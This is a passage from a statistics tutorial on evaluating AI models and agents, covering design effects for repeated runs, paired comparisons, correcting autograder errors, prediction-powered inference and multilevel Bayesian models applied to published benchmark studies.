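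The simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as the normal approximation did. Bowyer and colleagues say there is no sharp cutoff below which the approximation fails. It performs only mildly worse at 100 questions, and an evaluator with 1,000 independent questions can safely use Miller's formulas. With 20 questions, it makes sense to keep Miller's way of organizing the analysis but replace the intervals.

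### Several runs at each item

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 8 times on each of 100 items, and the agent passes half of the 800 runs. Runs on the same item are more alike than runs on different items. The within-item correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between items. Say ρ is 0.6, so the agent almost always passes some items and almost always fails others.

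Treating all 800 runs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/800), or 1.8 percentage points. That is wrong for both quantities the evaluator might want. For generalized accuracy, with n items and K runs of each, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/(nK) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) )

or 4.0 points. The factor 1 + (K − 1)ρ is the design effect, here 5.2, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size: the 800 runs are worth about 154 independent ones. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed and only the variation between runs matters. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(nK)), or 1.1 points. The naive figure is less than half the right size for one purpose and over half as large again as it should be for the other.

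The evaluator can get the 4.0 without knowing ρ by averaging the 8 runs at each item, taking the standard deviation of the 100 averages and dividing it by √100. The 1.1 is calculated from the variation among runs at the same item, which takes at least two runs per item to measure.

With the same budget of 800 runs, the evaluator could have used more items:

| Design | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
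|---|---|
| 100 items, 8 runs each | 4.0 points |
| 200 items, 4 runs each | 3.0 points |
| 400 items, 2 runs each | 2.2 points |
| 800 items, 1 run each | 1.8 points |

With only 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points after one run of each item and 4.0 after eight, and no number of runs would bring it below 3.9. Repeated runs help more in a case Miller works through, where items are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

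Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the noise with fewer runs. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

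### Items that share a source

Items can be related to each other, just as runs can, because a test may ask several questions about one text or draw many coding tasks from one project. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated all questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for shared passages. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same adjustment raised the standard error by only about 10%.

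The design effect also describes the loss of precision when several items share a source, with items per source in place of runs per item. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in the second case as in the first, but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

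Coding tasks from the same project had much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the project explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu estimates that those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

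An evaluator with few sources can't correct this from the data alone. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates, and resampling whole projects gave 0% with a single project, because the sample contained no information about how projects differ. Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot or from earlier public results and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. On the tests with few sources, this raised coverage for the average score to between 93% and 98%, but coverage for the score based on at least one success in 16 attempts still fell as low as 76%. The maths results come from one small model, so an evaluator of a much stronger agent should make a new estimate of ρ.

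### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, some of the noise cancels, because items hard for one are usually hard for the other. Suppose two versions of the security agent each attempt the same 50 tasks once. Version A finds the weakness in 30 and version B in 24. Both succeed on 22 tasks and both fail on 18, so A alone succeeds on 8 and B alone on 2.

An analyst who treats these as separate samples gets a difference of 12 points with a standard error of 9.9. A paired analysis uses the spread of the per-task differences, each +1, 0 or −1, which cuts the standard error to 6.2 points. The normal approximation then gives p = 0.051. An exact test uses only the 10 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 0.051 suggests, for the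 reason Bowyer and colleagues give. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing.

Miller's formula for the number of items needed is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance between items in the models' true difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average variance between runs on the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. The first factor is about 7.85 for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 items when ω² = 1/9 and there is no variation between runs.

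The same formula can be solved for the smallest difference that a given test can detect. For two agents like the earlier one, each run 8 times on each of 100 items, that difference is about 12 points if their true success rates on those items have a correlation of 0.5. These 1,600 runs could not reliably detect a 5-point improvement, so an evaluator looking for one should do this calculation before paying for them.

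Published rankings are often based on smaller differences. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, with 52.4% and 48.6% for two other models. All four figures match whole numbers of runs out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, the top two models differ by three runs. If the within-task correlation is 0.6, that difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even when estimating performance on those exact tasks only. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was therefore right to describe the models as performing at a similar level.

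### The same average with different consistency

A buyer may care about the variation between runs for its own sake. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that they call outcome consistency. If p̂_t is an agent's success rate at task t, the measure is the average over all T tasks of a squared distance from 50%:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

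Two agents can both average 50% and score differently. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0 in the long run. The first agent's owner can keep it away from the tasks it fails, which isn't possible with the second. A high score doesn't mean an agent performs well, since one that fails every task every time also scores 1.

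For an agent with an average success rate of 50%, long-run consistency equals the within-item correlation, so the agent with 100 items and 8 runs would score 0.6. When there are few runs per task, chance agreement between them raises the score. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0.2 on average, although its long-run score is 0. Consistency scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

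Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures, which also cover properties such as robustness to rewording. They found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The same group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) reports that agents often produced different outcomes when they repeated a task under identical conditions. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a task has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The group calls the findings preliminary, and they cover models released between early 2024 and late 2025, so a buyer of a newer agent should repeat the measurement.

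The Princeton group also found some wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. These errors made agents that were confident and correct look overconfident. When the group used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Evaluators often use an autograder, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists known biases in autograders, including a preference for longer answers and for answers from models in the grader's own family. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers about measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that graded answers automatically, only 14 (23%) compared the grader with human judgement.

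For a yes-or-no question, a grader can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose an autograder reads the security agent's transcripts and flags runs that went out of scope. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true violation rate is p, the expected share of flagged runs, q, is

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

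The first term counts violations caught and the second counts false alarms. Collecting the terms in p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the autograder flags 8% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated violation rate is then p = (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In 1,000 runs, the grader would correctly flag about 32 of 35 violations and wrongly flag about 48 clean runs. Most of its flags would be false, even though it grades about 95% of runs correctly.

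The result depends heavily on the specificity. With 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimated true rate would be 1.2%, and with 0.97 it would be 5.7%. Sensitivity matters much less when violations are rare. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 would only raise the estimate to 4.0%. An evaluator who estimates the specificity from 100 runs that humans have labelled clean gets a standard error of about 2 points, and this error alone leaves the true rate uncertain by about 2.5 points. Reducing the standard error of the specificity to 1 point would take about 475 clean runs. If the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which means the true rate is near zero or the assumed specificity is too low.

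When violations are rare, it often takes less work to have people read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the others. In the example, people would read the 80 flagged transcripts and find the 32 real violations, which removes all the false alarms. They would use the sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many violations the grader missed. This estimate would still be imprecise, because the grader missed only about 4 violations in 920 unflagged runs.

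The correction also assumes that the error rates from the labelled runs hold for the runs under test. A different agent may write in a style that the grader misclassifies more often. Suppose two agents both have a true violation rate of 3.5%, but the grader's specificity is 0.97 for one and 0.93 for the other. The grader would flag 6.1% of the first agent's runs and 9.9% of the second's, and an evaluator who applied one correction to both would report a difference in violation rates that does not exist.

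### Modelling the grader and the agent together

To detect that kind of problem, evaluators can put the grader into the same statistical model as the agents. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe AISI's framework for doing so. It uses generalized linear models, which relate an outcome to a weighted sum of factors. For a pass-or-fail grade and two agents, a model could be

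log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

where p is the probability of a pass, G is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a human, and M is +1 for one agent and −1 for the other. The coefficient β₁ is half the average gap between autograder and human, and β₂ is half the gap between the agents, both on the log-odds scale on the left. The coefficient β₃ shows whether the autograder treats the two agents differently, as it would if it favoured its own family. For grades from 1 to 10, the framework assumes a continuous hidden score that a set of cutpoints divides into ten grades.

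Researchers usually judge a grader by how closely it agrees with people. Low agreement doesn't show whether the grader is erratic or consistently harsh. An evaluator can adjust for harshness but has to average out or replace an erratic grader. In Dubois and colleagues' first example, a researcher and an autograder score the same 100 answers, and the posterior for β₁ clearly shows that the autograder gives lower scores. Researchers can add terms to test whether length raises a grade or whether graders disagree more on some items. The examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but not how real autograders behave.

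Dubois and colleagues suggest calling the two graders practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for β₁ lies within a small range around zero, and mention −0.18 to 0.18 as a common choice. That range is wide for safety work. Because β₁ is half the gap, a value of 0.18 would mean the autograder passes 54.5% of answers where a human would pass 45.5%. An evaluator should set the range based on how large an error would change the decision.

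### Prediction-powered inference, and when to collect new labels

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines many automatic grades with a few human ones and makes no assumption about how the grader errs. The evaluator has the autograder score N runs, draws a separate random sample of n runs from the same population, and has both the autograder and people score those. The estimate is

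average autograder score on the N runs + average of (human − autograder) on the n runs

The second term measures the autograder's average error and removes it. Suppose the autograder flags 8% of 1,000 runs. In the sample of 200, it raises 10 false alarms and misses 1 violation, so its average error is 9/200, an overestimate of 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 8% gives a corrected rate of 3.5%.

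The variance of the estimate is roughly Var(autograder)/N + Var(human − autograder)/n, so the method works well only if the differences between human and automatic grades vary little compared with the outcomes themselves. For a test with a 50% pass rate and a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding 1,000 automatic grades lowers it to 2.2 points, about the same as 500 human labels would give. In the violation example, the standard error is 1.8 points, worse than the 1.3 points from the 200 human labels alone, because there are more grading errors than real violations. A later version of the method gives the automatic grades less weight when they are noisy. With the best weight here, about one-third, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the 1,000 automatic grades improve only slightly on the human labels alone.

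Analysts can reuse old labels in the correction formula as long as the autograder, its instructions and the kind of transcript stay the same, even if violations become more or less common. A new agent or type of task needs at least a fresh check. The *Skewed Score* approach needs human grades for each agent that the autograder may be grading with bias. If a new agent has none, the analyst has to assume that the autograder's bias is the same as for the others. Prediction-powered inference requires people to label a new random sample from every population of runs that the evaluator reports on. This makes it the most labour-intensive of the methods to maintain and the safest when an agent has changed in ways that nobody has studied.

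Human labels contain errors too. In two of Ilia and Aziz's datasets, two people judged whether each answer to a factual question was correct. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.88 in one set and 0.75 in the other, where the questions were deliberately ambiguous (1 is perfect agreement). Ilia and Aziz therefore estimated each automated grader's sensitivity and specificity with a multilevel model that treats the correctness of every answer as uncertain. Judging whether an agent stayed in scope can be at least as ambiguous, so the labels used to correct a grader need a second annotator.

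## Multilevel models for results grouped by task, model and condition

Most evaluations produce results in groups. A company may test three versions of its security agent on 60 tasks from six families, with a small and a large token budget, and want to know which version is best, how much the larger budget helps and where the agent is weak. Analysing each family separately may leave too few runs in each to learn much. Pooling all the runs hides the differences between families and treats repeated runs of one task as independent. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed model, estimates all the groups at once and uses the results from every group to improve the estimate for each.

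### From logistic regression to a multilevel model

Each run succeeds with some probability p. Effects can't simply be added to p, because the total might fall below 0 or rise above 1, so logistic regression adds them on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For version j of the agent on item i under condition k:

success ~ Bernoulli(p)

logit(p) = μ + aⱼ + uᵢ + cₖ

Here μ is a baseline, aⱼ is the effect of the agent's version, uᵢ is the item's easiness, and cₖ is the effect of a condition such as a larger budget. Suppose μ = 0, a good version adds 0.5, and the larger budget adds 0.4. On a hard item with uᵢ = −1.5, the total with the larger budget is −0.6, which gives a 35% chance of success, compared with 27% on the smaller budget. On an easy item with uᵢ = +1.5, the larger budget raises the chance from 88% to 92%. The same effect on the log-odds scale therefore raises the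 chance of success by about 8 percentage points on the hard item and 4 on the easy one.

A plain logistic regression would estimate every uᵢ separately. If every run at an item succeeded, its estimate would be infinite. The multilevel model adds one line:

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

A multilevel model treats the item effects uᵢ as draws from a common distribution, whose spread σ it estimates from the data. Predictors such as task length can explain part of that spread. The analyst averages the success probability p over the test's items to estimate benchmark accuracy, or over new items drawn from the distribution to estimate generalized accuracy. Setting uᵢ to zero gives the chance of success on a typical item, which differs from the average. If the other terms add up to 1 on the log-odds scale and σ = 1.5, the agent has a 73% chance on a typical item but an average of about 67% over all items.

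Versions and conditions usually keep separate parameters with no common distribution, because there are few of them and the evaluator wants to know about each one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used this structure to study safety tests, with a random effect for each prompt and fixed effects for modality and search. The study also corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons. Pooling the prompt effects did not remove the need for this correction, because the model did not pool the condition effects.

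### Partial pooling in numbers

Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs in one task family and 80 of 100 in another. Across all families, the average log-odds is 0, or 50%, and the families' log-odds have a standard deviation of σ = 0.8. The model's estimate for each family is approximately a weighted average on the log-odds scale:

estimate = w × (the family's own log-odds) + (1 − w) × (the overall mean)

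w = σ² / (σ² + s²), where s² ≈ 1 / (n × p̂ × (1 − p̂))

The term s² is the sampling variance of the family's own log-odds, which falls as the number of runs n grows.

| Family | Observed rate | Weight on own data, w | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.51 | 67% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.91 | 78% |

The small family's estimate moves further towards 50% because chance could more easily explain its 80%. How far the estimates move also depends on σ. If the families hardly differed, with σ = 0.1, the estimates would fall to just over 50% for the small family and 55% for the large one. If the families differed enormously, both estimates would stay close to 80%. The model estimates σ from the differences between groups, so with only two or three groups, the prior on σ largely determines how strongly the model pools small samples.

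Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group to be higher or lower than the others. This assumption fails if the evaluator knows that one task family contains tempting ways to leave the authorized scope and the others don't. The model should not pull that family's out-of-scope rate towards theirs, so the evaluator can add a term for the presence of temptations. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates also helps, because pooling can obscure a result such as 4 violations in 5 runs in a small family, which a safety reviewer needs to see.

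### The HiBayES workflow

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework for fitting such models to evaluation results. Counting the check of fit as a step of its own, the work has six steps:

1. **Specify the model.** The analyst chooses a distribution for the outcomes, such as the binomial for counts of passes, and decides which effects to include and which groups share a distribution.
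2. **Check the prior.** The analyst draws parameters from the priors, simulates results from them and asks whether those results are plausible. This prior predictive check needs no data.
3. **Sample.** The posterior usually has no simple formula, so a program explores it with Markov chains, sequences of random draws that visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Luettgau and colleagues use four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws, which they discard, and 2,000 to 4,000 draws that they keep.
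4. **Check convergence.** The four chains should agree. A statistic called R̂ compares them and should be close to 1. There should be few or no divergences, which are warnings that the program could not follow the shape of the posterior. The draws should also be worth enough independent ones.
5. **Check the fit.** The analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Luettgau and colleagues mention this posterior predictive check but do not cover it.
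6. **Compare models.** They use a score called WAIC, which estimates how well each model would predict new data by measuring its fit and subtracting a penalty for flexibility.

Steps 4 and 5 detect different faults. Convergence shows that the program computed the posterior correctly for the model it was given, but a badly wrong model can still converge perfectly. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of 72 separately trained language models, gives a good convergence report, with four chains of 4,000 draws, no divergences and R̂ of at most 1.01 throughout. A reader would still need a posterior predictive check to know whether the statistical model described the data well.

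*HiBayES*, the UK AISI software that implements the framework, reads logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool. AISI intends it for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models, so it does not replace the judgement needed in the first step.

### Coding and reasoning: a case with thousands of items

In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The multilevel model gave a posterior mean of 0.47 for coding (95% credible interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (95% credible interval 0.83 to 0.85).

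An ordinary comparison of two proportions accepts samples of unequal size, and here it gives a difference of 37 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5. The paper argues that conventional methods handle this case badly because a paired t-test needs two samples of equal size, but a paired test doesn't apply because the two domains contain different items. Conventional 95% intervals from the same results would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the model's. The paper also warns that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals, but a bar of one standard error either side covers only about 68%, while the model's intervals cover 95%.

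The two approaches do differ on overall performance. Pooling all 8,025 items gives 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The multilevel model puts the overall figure at about 68%, midway between the two domains on the log-odds scale. Luettgau and colleagues call 78% an overestimate, which is correct if the domains should count equally. If the mix of items matched what users will ask, 78% would be the right figure.

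In a second example, UK AISI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items. According to the announcement of *HiBayES*, the framework found differences similar to those from t-tests. With samples this large, a multilevel model's main benefits are that it describes the whole structure at once and extends easily to more models and domains.

### The same prior with 20 items in each domain

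Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for small samples, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Priors matter far more in samples this small. In the two-domain example, the spread between domains has a HalfNormal(0.1) prior, which is the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. This prior implies a 95% probability that two domains differ by less than about 0.31 on the log-odds scale, which near 50% is roughly the gap between 46% and 54%.

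The observed success rates, 47% and 84%, are about 1.8 apart on the log-odds scale. Under the prior, a gap that large has a probability of less than one in a million. With thousands of items, the data outweigh the prior, which moves the estimates by less than a percentage point.

Now suppose the evaluator could run only 20 items in each domain, and the model solved 9 coding items (45%) and 17 reasoning items (85%). Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02, which is fair evidence of a difference even with so few items. The multilevel model with the HalfNormal(0.1) prior would give estimates of about 63% and 65%. Nearly all of the 40-point gap would be treated as chance, because the prior makes large differences between domains very unlikely. With a HalfNormal(1) prior, the estimates would be about 49% and 78%.

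A prior predictive check would have exposed the problem before anyone ran the test. The same model can score 50% on one kind of task and 85% on another, so anyone who has worked with language models would immediately doubt a simulation in which the domains almost always lie within 8 points of each other. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* used wider priors, HalfNormal(1.0) for the spread between items and HalfNormal(0.5) for the spread between training runs. No single value is correct for every study, so it is important to report the results under more than one prior, especially when there are few groups.

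### Deciding whether two models perform equally well

Luettgau and colleagues compare two language models using their 95% intervals. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals do not overlap, and that the models perform equivalently if one interval lies wholly inside the other. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive.

That last rule can treat a lack of data as evidence of equivalence. Suppose agent A succeeds in 500 of 1,000 runs and agent B in 5 of 10. With uniform priors, the interval for A is 47% to 53% and the interval for B is 23% to 77%. A's interval lies inside B's, so the agents count as equivalent under the rule, although B could easily be 20 points better or worse. Running B fewer times would widen its interval and make the agents more likely to count as equivalent.

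The rule for differences, by contrast, requires more evidence than necessary. If two agents succeed in 50% and 55% of 1,000 runs each, their intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is 5 percentage points plus or minus 4.4, which excludes zero.

A better method is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference and compare it with a margin fixed in advance. If the client considers any gap below 5 points unimportant, the relevant number is the probability that the true difference lies between −5 and +5 points. For agents A and B, that probability is about 26%. Even if B's observed rate stayed at 50%, B would need more than 600 runs for it to reach 95%.

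*Measuring LLM Effectiveness* (Kuhn and Couch, 2025) compares three language models on 25 programming questions, with three runs of each. A mixed model estimated that Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of reaching a higher grade were 1.73 times those of GPT 4.1, with a p-value of 0.156. The Bayesian version gave a 92.1% probability that Claude was better. The two results agree closely, since half of 0.156 is 0.078, and 1 − 0.078 is about 92%. The Bayesian result is easier to act on but provides no more evidence. Using it to judge whether the models are equivalent would also require specifying how small a difference is negligible.

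*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used a stated margin to assess whether truncation biased evaluation results. When nine groups of results were analysed separately, six showed a negligible effect and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine counted as negligible. The paper defends pooling as a principled use of the other groups' data, which is reasonable if the nine groups are exchangeable. But if truncation matters only under certain conditions, pooling would tend to hide the groups where it does, so more runs would be worthwhile for the three undecided groups wherever an error would have serious consequences.

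### Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails

The third HiBayES example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time.

A binomial model with a single success rate cannot produce this pattern. If every task had a 50% success rate, ten runs would all end the same way on only one task in 512. The beta-binomial model gives each task its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution:

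θᵢ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

The average rate is p, and a low φ pushes the rates for individual tasks towards 0 and 1. The correlation between two runs on the same task is 1/(φ + 1). A correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example with 100 items and eight runs each, corresponds to φ = 0.67. With that φ and an average rate of 50%, the model predicts that ten runs on the same task will all have the same outcome for about 47% of tasks.

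Luettgau and colleagues used WAIC to compare a beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort, a binomial model that included it, and a binomial model without it. The beta-binomial model scored best, which supports their recommendation to use it for agents. They also take this result as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the beta-binomial model and the model without reasoning effort also have different outcome distributions, so comparing those two cannot isolate the effect of effort. Their estimates of the effect are more direct evidence. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones.

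A single Beta distribution can still be too simple for some benchmarks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several Beta distributions, so that tasks can form clusters of different difficulty. With five trials per task, this mixture closely matched the results from 80 trials. The method also treats different wordings of a prompt as tasks, so an evaluator can run each wording a few times and estimate how much performance varies between them.

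### What NIST gained from mixed models

The largest public demonstration on benchmark data is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the study behind NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. The study evaluated 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). It also used simulated data, for which the true accuracy was known.

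NIST compared three methods. The simplest averages the scores and estimates the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by √n. A second, "regression-free" method also uses averages but takes account of repeated runs on each item. The third is a generalized linear mixed model like the one above. In NIST's illustration from GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different interval widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple intervals were much wider than the regression-free ones because the simple method included uncertainty about the choice of items. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals were widest, the regression-free ones narrower and the mixed model's narrowest.

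A mixed model also separates the variance between questions from the variance across repeated runs of the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Models tended to give consistent results on each table question, but some of these questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, more of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same question. With a fixed total number of runs, an evaluator would gain most from extra questions on the table task, while repeated runs would be more useful on the logic task.

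Estimates of each item's difficulty can help evaluators find faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels (such as "undergraduate" or "expert") hardly predicted how hard questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, evaluators should not rely on such labels to choose a "hard" subset for testing models.

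### When a narrower interval is too narrow

Keller and colleagues found that the mixed model gave correct estimates when it was well specified. Its extra precision depends on additional assumptions. A model like the one above assumes that item effects follow a bell curve and that a condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every item. NIST points out that analysts can check some of these assumptions and may discover problems with the benchmark in the process.

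*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot with 20 items, illustrates the risk. Its multilevel model gave a narrower interval than a method that makes weaker assumptions about how results within an item are related. The paper attributes the difference partly to the assumption that items are exchangeable and partly to the Laplace approximation, a computational shortcut that replaces the posterior with a bell curve around its peak and can understate the tails in small samples. It leaves a full sampling analysis for later work.

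*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared language models' and human reviewers' comments on scientific papers. For the difference in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer, a paired test on per-paper averages gave p = 0.046, while a mixed model of individual comments gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the mixed model's smaller p-value to greater statistical power. The mixed model allowed for some papers being harder than others, but it assumed that the gap between the two reviewers was the same on every paper. If the gap varies from paper to paper, the mixed model's p-value would be too small.

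The security agent could have the same problem. Suppose the difference between two versions varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks, this variation alone gives the average difference a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points. A model with only an item effect leaves this variation out. Adding an interaction, often called a random slope, fixes this by letting the difference between versions vary by task.

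### When the scaffold changes the ranking

Interactions are especially important for agents because a language model may work well in one scaffold and badly in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted multilevel models to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, with effects for tasks, language models and scaffolds, and for each pair of these. They then estimated reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For language models tested on n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, it is

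σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i × n_a))

σ_M² is the variance between language models. The interaction variance σ_IM² measures how much their relative performance changes between tasks, σ_MA² does the same for scaffolds, and σ_e² is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing σ_IM² and σ_e² but leaves σ_MA²/n_a unchanged. For example, if σ_M² and σ_MA² are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. With eight scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89.

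On the nine benchmarks analysed most closely, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking language models. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the language model rankings by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

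A client who is buying a finished agent needs only the first kind of ranking. A developer choosing a language model to build on needs the second, and should test the candidates in several scaffolds. The exact figures are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The prior has a lot of influence with so few groups, as it did with the two domains in HiBayES.

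### A trial with only nine completions

Multilevel models can also combine results from people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on five laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The main outcome, chosen before the trial, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of 77 participants with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided p-value of 0.759.

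The trial found no significant increase in completion, but this does not show that language models made no difference, since the interval extends from a reduction by three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the much lower rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

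They then fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks, which contained many more successes than the core sequence. The model they selected pooled the tasks partially and included an effect for each participant's skill. For the core sequence, it estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. For new participants on a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one from the main analysis by coincidence.)

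If the model is right, the post-hoc estimate supports the claim that a modest benefit on a typical task is more likely than not. It does not establish a 40% improvement, and the interval includes a reduction of about a quarter. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, and picked the model from four candidates by how well each predicted held-out results. The other candidates gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. Predicting performance on a new task also requires estimating how much tasks differ, and five tasks provide little information about that.

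For a safety decision, the upper part of the distribution matters more than whether the effect is statistically significant. If the posterior is roughly normal on the log scale, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 implies about a 13% probability that the language models at least doubled success on a typical task. A developer who had set a doubling as the threshold for stronger safeguards could not use this trial to rule out a doubling, even for the models of mid-2025.

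## Modelling ability against task length: METR's time horizon

Multilevel models estimate each item's difficulty from the test results. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It puts each language model's ability on the same scale as a time horizon, usually the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate depends on the tasks, the human completion times and the shape of the curve METR fits.

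### From exam questions to task lengths

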